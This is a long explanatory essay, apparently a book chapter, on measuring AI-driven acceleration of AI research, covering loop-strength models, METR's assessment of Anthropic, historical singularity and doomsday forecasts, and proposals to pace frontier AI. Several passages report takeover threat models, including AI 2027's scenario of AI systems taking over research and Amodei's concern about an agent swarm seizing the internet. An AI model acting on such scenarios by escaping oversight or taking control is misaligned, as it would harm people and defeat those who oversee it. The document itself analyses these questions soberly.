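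An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but the gain over the last four would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect a pattern like this, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The calculation is therefore most useful for showing what to measure, and gives little evidence that the loop was too weak in September 2026.

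### Naam's lower estimate

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) gave a more sceptical estimate the same month. He thinks the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' values imply that it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

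This gap doesn't require a different theory, and Naam links his chart of the loop's strength to Cunningham and colleagues' paper. The last row of the table shows how one adjustment can produce it. If labour makes up a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's spending, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total by only 59 per cent:

$$4^{1/3} \approx 1.59$$

The loop strength falls from 0.56 to 0.19, inside Naam's range. Starting from the lower self-reports in METR's survey, a gain of 1.4 times over 16 points, gives a similarly low strength of 0.14, even with no further discount for computing power. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how far to trust engineers' reports of their own productivity, and how much of that productivity turns into research.

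Naam also has more general reasons for doubt, summarised in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* He argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of research, that returns are diminishing, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. That last point was the easiest to check, and new evidence on it appeared within six weeks.

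### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the closest look outsiders have had at AI's effect on its own development inside a company. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's benchmark scores, computing power and staffing, including data on unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic had previously found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's scores on AECI, its own version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

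METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. People still directed the research and mostly used AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

The estimate is less certain than the headlines about a doubling suggested. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving faster at these than at other parts of research.

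Estimates of the acceleration also depend on which models are included. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see a steady pace with a single jump at Mythos. Adding the latest unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who track public releases may therefore be slow to notice a change, and they can't check the unreleased models that show it.

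They also can't check much of the rest, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, and he promised a separate analysis by Anthropic. His reason for the redactions makes sense if the speed-up is real, but it would also be convenient if the evidence were weak. However, METR saw that evidence and stands by its conclusions.

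The dispute extends to earlier models. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Shortly before METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee.

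The same essay mentions sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom suspects that spending on computing power is driving Anthropic's progress. METR's answer covers only part of this objection, because it deals with computing power used for training. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its R&D computing power for final training runs and the rest mainly for experiments. A sharp increase in experiments could speed up progress even if training runs kept growing at the same rate.

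Computing power also depends partly on AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include money. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which help to produce more capable AI. This loop can strengthen the acceleration even if AI never makes a discovery, but it is slower than the loop through algorithms because it requires building data centres.

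### Twice as fast without running away

A doubled pace sounds like the start of a self-sustaining process, but a loop below the threshold can produce it too. Suppose that every improvement leads to half as much further improvement. The total effect of each outside contribution, such as a new chip or a new employee, is then

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 2$$

For a loop of strength $s$ below 1, the same sum gives $1/(1-s)$. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress eventually settles at that many times the pace it would have without feedback, as long as staff and computing power keep growing at their old rates and the elasticities stay constant. If staff and computing power stopped growing, progress would slow.

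This makes the three estimates comparable. For METR, the table includes 80 per cent of the extra pace, which gives a pace 1.72 times the old one.

| Estimate | Loop strength | Long-run pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 0.24 | 1.3 times |
| METR, Anthropic's models only | 0.42 | 1.7 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.56 | 2.3 times |

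METR's main result is thus closer to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation than to Naam's, though the bottom of METR's range would fit Naam's. All four rows are below the threshold. METR's result is good evidence that AI assists AI research at Anthropic, and fair evidence that this help has grown, because AI's estimated share of the acceleration rose over the year. The result doesn't show that the process sustains itself.

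It doesn't rule that out either. The formula describes where progress would settle, and Anthropic's had not settled. A loop whose strength had recently risen above 1 could also have doubled the old pace by October and still been accelerating towards a much faster one. METR reported that employees using the most capable internal model estimated they were 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, this further doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. If labour is a third of research effort, the limit is about 1.5 points.

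### A reproduction number for AI

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains more generally why speed is the wrong thing to look at. His "reproduction number" resembles the one for epidemics, which gives the number of people whom each patient infects. An outbreak can grow quickly for a while because many infected travellers arrive, even if each one infects fewer than one other person. Similarly, AI can advance quickly because companies keep adding chips and staff. Burtsev defines

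$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

where $a$ is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. The fraction $\chi$ is the part of this gain that survives testing, review and training to reach the next system, and $\sigma$ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose that a gain could raise productivity by 20 per cent, that half of this gets through, and that the next gain is 8 per cent harder to find. The reproduction number is then $0.5 \times 0.20 / 0.08 = 1.25$, so small gains grow from one cycle to the next. If only a third got through, it would be 0.83 and they would fade.

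In the basic model, extra money and computing power speed up the feedback and the exhaustion of ideas equally, so they don't change the reproduction number. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. Self-amplification with a reproduction number just above 1 may at first look like ordinary progress. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast gains can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.25 and six months between systems, a gain can grow by at most 25 per cent per cycle, so it takes at least 19 months to double.

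The number can also fall back below 1 as good ideas run out. In Burtsev's illustration, $\sigma$ rises from 2 to 10 by the time AI has covered four-fifths of the distance to the limit of its current methods. If $\chi a$ stays at 5, the reproduction number falls from 2.5 at the start to 1 at three-fifths of the distance and 0.5 at four-fifths. A new kind of algorithm could move the limit and start the process again.

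$\chi$ can be high even when people still work in the laboratory. A company whose staff quickly check and adopt its AI's findings may pass on more of the gain than one whose fully automatic system produces work that fails its tests. The share of research that Claude leads is therefore a poor proxy for $\chi$.

Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories' own loops each have a strength of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they reach 1.1. On this view, McCandlish's worry about helping competitors makes sense, since each published method strengthens the links between companies. Measurements at one company could also miss an acceleration across the industry.

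Burtsev cites Cunningham and colleagues' condition, which has nearly the same form as his. His version adds the delay between systems and the links between companies, but no measurements, and his numerical scenarios are illustrations. The reproduction number is precisely defined, but its value will remain unknown until someone estimates $\chi$, $a$ and $\sigma$ over several generations of models.

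### Do the gains always level off?

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 experiment in AI self-improvement, improved over 80 rounds, although its frozen language model limits what that shows about open-ended improvement. El Louadi therefore overstates the case when he writes, later in 2025 in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, that every experiment designed to test self-improvement has produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off.

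El Louadi's examples mostly don't address whether a model can help to build a better one, which is self-improvement in Good's sense. He says the gains of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models level off after two to four extra reasoning steps, which limits how much one model benefits from thinking longer about a problem.

His graph of progress since 2012 has a more basic flaw. It shows a straight line, but he calculated the line from the growth of computing power and a fixed rule that converts computing power into performance. Better algorithms would change that rule, but he kept it fixed, so the line would have stayed straight however much AI had contributed. A second graph shows yearly gains on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. Scores on MMLU can't exceed 100 per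 cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

Two of his other points hold up better. One is that people chose the goals, data and search methods in all these experiments, which is consistent with METR's finding that people still direct the research at Anthropic. The other is that companies were spending ever more to keep progress going. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support this, according to Noahpinion. They find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

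There are good reasons to expect at least some gains to level off. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the work before further progress depends on the rest. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The researchers expect the largest gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, such as finding new model designs. AI progress might therefore accelerate on narrow, easily checked tasks without accelerating on much else.

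Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a similar prediction based on experience building models. It expects models to become central to the work, but more effort to go into repetition and waste as a company adds agents and computing power. Progress would then be closer to linear than explosive.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact about checking. Noahpinion quotes him as saying that AI research has answers a computer can check, and that in every field with such answers, AI has gone from below most people to above the best within a few years. He calculates that one automated researcher, working around the clock and about ten times as fast as a person, would do roughly 50 times as much work each week. Computers can check the answers in much of AI research, but decisions about which experiments to run are harder to score. Because computing power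 is scarce, 50 times as much labour also wouldn't necessarily allow 50 times as many experiments.

Data could be another limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines several versions of this objection, including the claim that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

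Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies publish how much they spend on running AI for research, and ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The most useful of their suggestions would be a randomised trial, in which a company gives some teams its newest model, leaves others with the previous one for a few months, and compares their research results. If the models were three ECI points apart, teams with the newer model should achieve about 50 per cent more at the 15 per cent threshold, or about 30 per cent more if the 9 per cent estimate is right. The company would need many teams to distinguish between these results, and would have to repeat the trial with each new model.

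## Dated predictions and how they have fared

People have been putting dates on a singularity for more than sixty years, and some of those dates have passed, whereas outsiders have measured AI's effect on its own development for only a year or two. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) gave the most exact date, Friday, 13 November 2026, in *Doomsday*. They fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity at about that time. Their forecast uses the same kind of equation as models of an intelligence explosion, though it had nothing to do with machines, and we now know how it turned out.

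### A curve through two thousand years

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they have to compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his co-authors, who worked in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, thought that people might do the opposite. People can communicate and form "coalitions" against nature, so a larger population might develop better technology, live better and grow faster still. If the growth rate rises with the number of people $N$ in this way, then

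$$N = \frac{K}{\tau^{k}}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of years left until "doomsday". The three of them collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the constants that gave the smallest squared errors. They got 179 billion for $K$, 0.99 for $k$ and 2026.87 for the date, give or take five and a half years. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent. Because $k$ is almost exactly 1, the population doubles every time half of the remaining years have gone by. From 1960, the next doublings would take about 33 years, then 17, then 8.

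The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and still found it hard to say whether he meant the article as a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. Many readers took it at face value. In 1963, a chemical industry witness cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee as a reason to use pesticides, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

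The table compares the fitted curve with the years when the population passed round numbers, as given in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

| Year | Fitted curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |

For about thirty years after the article appeared, the world's population was larger than the curve predicted. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The curve also did better than conventional projections, which "repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s", according to the economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach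 Infinity* (2026). According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), the demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable. The forecast did prove unreliable, but not as quickly as Dorn expected.

### When and why population left the curve

Published dates for the departure span forty years. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, dates it to 1960. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) states that it became evident in the late 1970s. MacEachern dates it to about 1993, and Yakovenko to after 2000. Most of the disagreement disappears once we separate the growth rate from the total population.

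Growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The formula required only about 1.5 per cent that year and would not have required 2.3 per cent until 1984, so the population was running ahead of it. But the required rate kept rising while the actual rate fell. Between 1974 and 1987, the population grew by about 1.7 per cent a year and the curve by about 2.2 per cent. The total still stayed above the curve until about 1993, so anyone watching only the total would have noticed the change some thirty years after growth peaked.

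Yakovenko's later date comes partly from his choice of plot. He plots $1/N$, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line falling to zero, and sees the points leave the line after 2000. This is a good way to spot a hyperbola, but it makes large gaps near the end look small. His fitted curve gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion.

The forecast failed because population growth came mainly from falling death rates, which can fall only so far. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that people were not having many more children, but more of their children were surviving thanks to sanitation, nutrition and the germ theory of disease. These advances came from cooperation and shared knowledge, which supports part of the coalition argument. But parents who expect their children to live tend to have fewer. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali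 v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) also lists family planning, contraception, women's education and the cost of raising children in cities. No one could have learned from the 24 estimates that the main cause of growth was about to run out.

Demographers objected in 1960 that a population can't double in less time than it takes to have a baby. The curve requires a doubling in nine months once 18 months remain before it reaches infinity, which would have been in the spring of 2025. Ord describes the same limit for AI, where a minimum generation time rules out an infinity.

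Yakovenko also finds that no single curve fits the whole period. In his analysis, population followed a slower curve until about 1700, which would have reached infinity in the year 3130, and then switched to one that would reach it in 2030. He attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Von Foerster and colleagues had claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. If Yakovenko is right, the trend of her time would have put it about eleven centuries too late. Birchenall gives an example of the opposite error, in which someone extrapolating Neolithic trends in 200 BCE would have expected today's population by the year 1000. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that fitting the same kind of curve to world economic output gives another doomsday, Saturday, 23 July 2005.

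The 1960 forecast made a claim about the world only by assuming that the coalition mechanism would keep working, and that assumption proved false. The forecast could be defended as conditional, because its subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and the article proposes halving the birth rate, which is roughly what happened. But the same defence would rescue any extrapolation, since every extrapolation is correct on the condition that its trend continues.

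Yakovenko has since predicted that the world's population will peak in 2030 at about 8.23 billion. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. Popular Science already puts the population at around 8.3 billion, though Yakovenko uses a World Bank series that runs slightly lower. His formula, which he offers as a fit to the data, assumes that population peaks in the year when the old curve would have become infinite. It has the same weakness as the curve it replaces, and we will know within a few years whether it predicts any better.

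Thirty years of good predictions were not enough to show that the growth would continue. An AI capability curve that has held for five or ten years deserves less trust, unless someone can explain what keeps its growth rate rising and when that cause would stop.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The best-known predictions about machines are much less exact. The table quotes each one and gives its status at the end of November 2026.

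| Prediction | Terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "more probable than not" that someone builds an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century" | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years | Impossible to score |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | Open |
| Kurzweil, for 2029 | AI can "do everything that any human being can do" | Open |
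| Kurzweil, for 2045 | "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI | Impossible to score as worded |

Good is the only one of the three who gave something like a probability. His prediction was wrong, but he had called it only "more probable than not". If that means 51 per cent, his Brier score is 0.26, about the same as for a coin toss.

Vinge predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Nobody can say whether they existed by 2023, because the only clear proof would be to create it with that year's technology. His prediction that superhuman intelligence itself would arrive between 2005 and 2030 is easier to judge, and it has four years left. Few people would accept Musk's announcement in November that superintelligence had arrived as proof that Vinge was right.

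*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes both of Kurzweil's claims. His prediction for 2029 is much broader than his bet with Kapor. He will win the bet if a machine passes the Turing test in 2029, which it could do by typing, but the prediction could still fail because "everything that any human being can do" includes plumbing and nursing. For 2045, he predicts a billionfold increase, or about thirty doublings, in "effective intelligence". Doublings of computing power could be counted, but nobody has a scale for effective intelligence.

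Kurzweil's record on nearer dates is mixed. In 2010, he judged 86 per cent of his own predictions accurate, but some independent estimates are much lower. Armstrong and colleagues, who had volunteers assess the predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, describe the results as surprisingly good but found his self-assessment very inaccurate, which they say casts some doubt on his later predictions. He also expected economic growth to speed up. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* checks this against American data for 2002 to 2024 and finds no obvious increase. Growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. In 2024, Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle". His theory implies that growth should speed up before the singularity, so the lack of faster growth already counts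 against it, ahead of 2045.

### Is it always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, provides the best-known evidence for the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. The paper covers 257 published predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates were scattered over many decades and showed no sign of converging. More than a third fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made.

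Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated this in 2014. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts explained that Armstrong and Sotala had mistaken a column recording how people arrived at their predictions for one recording expertise, which the data didn't include. Both agreed with her correction. Critics still quote the original result to argue that AI researchers know no more than journalists. That may be true when it comes to dates, but this study doesn't show it.

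The predictions still cluster after the correction, but this only partly supports the joke. Most of them did not place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and a prediction of twenty years is not wrong just because it is popular. If human-level AI arrives in 2032, everyone who predicted in 2012 that it was twenty years away will have been right.

A better test is to follow the same source over time, because the joke implies that the wait never gets shorter. Kurzweil was already betting on 2029 in 2002, so his wait has shrunk from 27 years to three. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked published AI researchers when there will be an even chance that machines can outperform people at every task. The researchers may be wrong, but their median wait fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The predicted date also moved earlier between the last two surveys, from about 2060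 to 2047.

In October 2026, the economist John Quiggin titled a blog post "The Singularity has been postponed". That description fits forecasters who replace a missed date with a later one, but it fits Musk less well, because he has tended to announce that the singularity is here or about to begin. Marcus traces these announcements back to 2017. Postponement is easiest to show when forecasters publish their old dates next to their new ones, as the *AI 2027* team has done.

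### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's own median estimate at the time was 2028, so the scenario was not quite a forecast for 2027. By November 2025, he had moved his estimate to around 2030.

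The scenario makes many numerical predictions, so it can be checked. One was that AI agents would solve 85 per cent of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best published scores that summer were about 75 per cent. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent.

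These percentages translate into dates. The scenario has AI systems that outperform the best human programmers by March 2027, 23 months after publication:

$$\frac{23}{0.65} \approx 35 \text{ months} \qquad\qquad \frac{23}{0.75} \approx 31 \text{ months}$$

They would arrive in March 2028 at 65 per cent of the pace and in November 2027 at 75 per cent, a difference of about four months.

This calculation assumes a constant ratio, which is doubtful. The scenario's progress in 2025 mostly continued existing trends, and its explosion comes in 2027, when AI does the research. So the grades so far cover only the least controversial part. Progress could match the scenario perfectly for two years and then fail to explode, just as population matched its curve for three decades and then stopped.

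Self-grading also has problems, because forecasters who mark their own work decide which statements count as predictions, how to interpret vague ones and how much weight each deserves. Kurzweil's 86 per cent shows that this can greatly inflate a score, even when nobody intends to mislead. Kokotajlo and his colleagues deserve more trust, because they published the numbers in advance and gave themselves an unflattering result. But somebody else should judge whether "most qualitative predictions are on schedule". Independent graders could repeat what Armstrong and colleagues did with Kurzweil, ideally without knowing whose predictions they were marking.

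### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts differ by decades, largely because they concern different events. Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, and the dates below come from its July 2026 list of questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Grace and colleagues conducted for AI Impacts in late 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed both a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term questions, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

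| Source | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | One system passes a fairly easy Turing test, a language puzzle test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and hard exams, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
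| AI Impacts | Machines could fully take over every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

In the AI Impacts survey, the median date for machines doing every task better than people is 69 years earlier than the one for machines being able to take over every occupation. This is strange because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do the first should also be able to do the second. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about tasks and the rest about occupations, so the gap probably comes from the wording. If a change of wording can move the median by 69 years, the exact year is weak evidence of when machines will do either.

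The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 applies only if most of its expert panel agrees, before 2100, that AGI exists. The experts gave that a median chance of 80 per cent. Half of that implies roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and an even chance only some time later. A headline that "experts expect AGI in 2050" would therefore overstate their confidence.

None of the events in the table is an intelligence explosion. Someone could expect all of them within a decade and still think progress would be steady afterwards. Someone could also accept 2116 as the date when machines can do every job, but expect an explosion in AI research long before then.

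### Errors in both directions

Good and *AI 2027* expected too much too soon, but forecasters have also expected too little. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked, among other things, whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 per cent and experts on AI at 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. The Brier scores are

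$$(0.023 - 1)^2 \approx 0.95 \qquad\qquad (0.086 - 1)^2 \approx 0.84$$

where 1 is the worst possible score. One question can't show that a group forecasts badly, but the same tournament's participants also underestimated progress on several other AI benchmarks. The institute has since said that recent results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

Superforecasters did slightly worse here than AI experts. They tend to start from how often things have happened before, which works well for elections and wars but badly when a quantity is growing exponentially, because the past then contains very little of the growth. Demographers made a similar mistake in the 1960s and 1970s, when their population forecasts were less accurate than a curve heading for infinity.

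Forecasters have underestimated progress on tests with clear answers, such as olympiad problems and exams, but failed predictions of machines that can do everything mostly gave dates that were too early, as did Kurzweil's prediction of economic growth. The record therefore gives more reason to move the dates for Metaculus's exams earlier than to do the same for replacing every worker.

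## Regulatory proposals as a test of seriousness

It can take years to find out whether a forecaster's date was right, but readers can examine a proposed rule immediately. Someone who wants a law against runaway AI has to say what would trigger it, what people must then do, who would check and who would pay. "Companies should develop AI with care" specifies none of these. To propose that "a company must stop training for three months if its best model improves as much in a month as it used to in a year", someone has to choose a measure of improvement and a baseline. Anyone can ask for a rule that binds only other people, so a proposal is better evidence of seriousness if it would also restrict the person making it.

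### Vinge's doubt and Joy's proposal

Vinge thought in 1993 that a ban on superhuman machines could not work. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government were "in deadly fear" of them, because each advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage. A ban, he argued, would only ensure that somebody else built them first. How competitors responded to past bans is evidence for or against this claim.

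Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might copy themselves out of control. Writing in *Wired*, Joy (2000) rejected defensive shields as either unworkable or as dangerous as the threat. He called instead for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research behind them. He cited as a precedent the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. An international convention followed in 1972.

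The United States gave up biological weapons without losing its military lead, which supports Joy. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly built a huge programme, as Vinge's argument would predict. Biological weapons were also easier to give up than AI, because they earn no money and can infect the army that uses them.

Joy acknowledged that enforcement would require inspectors to check laboratories and computer networks "on an unprecedented scale", companies to reveal some of their secrets, and scientists to have the courage to report violations. He also saw that violations are harder to detect the more forbidden work resembles permitted work. Nuclear tests can be detected by the radioactivity they release, but an AI system that writes code for its successor looks much like one that writes code for a customer. Joy named whole fields rather than particular experiments, so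 a laboratory that agreed with him would not have known which work to stop.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight. More (2000), in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic". Ten years later, the legal scholar John McGinnis argued that a ban on AGI would fail partly because people could easily hide the work. Training today's largest models is harder to hide because it takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could find such a data centre but would still have to learn what its computers were doing.

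### Four recent proposals

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, introduced the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers, more than 50,000 according to AI Safety Newsletter, want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, came from people who build the technology. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the first signers included chief executives and chief scientists. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the signers, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*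 (2026): outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, then limits agreed on by companies and governments in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Ord suggested a much smaller step, that governments require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer | Cost to the proposers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Stop until scientists and the public agree | Not named | Small for signers who don't build AI |
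| "Pacing the Frontier" | None yet | Develop tools for slowing down | US government, with other countries | Slower growth for their employers, if anyone uses the tools |
| Amodei, evaluators | Being a leading AI company | Give outsiders lasting, employee-like access | Anthropic's own promise, and governments for its rivals | Anthropic reveals its methods and mistakes |
| Amodei, limits on progress | Progress above a limit that nobody has set | Slow down | Companies and governments together | Slower growth, shared with rivals |
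| Ord | Being a leading laboratory | Report generation times | Government | None |

The Statement would impose the strictest requirement of these proposals, a ban on developing superintelligence, but its trigger is the hardest to apply. If researchers can recognise superintelligence only by testing a finished system, the ban would take effect too late. A workable version would prohibit an earlier step, such as training runs above a certain size. The conditions for lifting the ban are easier to make precise. For example, a law could require that 80 per cent of surveyed AI researchers consider the development plan safe.

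The letter specifies no trigger for action. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it doesn't call for a pause, and Fortune (2026) called its language "notably careful and slightly vague". But the signers' reason was that the world lacks the tools to control the pace, and people who believe this can't sensibly name a speed limit yet. The newsletter thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports the request as preparation for future coordination.

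Signing carried some risk, though probably not much, since the heads of some of the companies signed too. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signers, or 24 per cent, stayed anonymous. Some may have feared for their careers, while others may value their privacy.

Amodei's essay is easier to check against observation because it contains a forecast. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says "could", so a year without such an attack would not refute him. But if tests in September 2027 showed that the best agents were still far from being able to do this, his reason for haste would be weaker.

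Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That might prevent misuse, but it wouldn't interrupt self-improvement, because a company can use its best model to build the next one without releasing it to customers.

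### What a speed limit would involve

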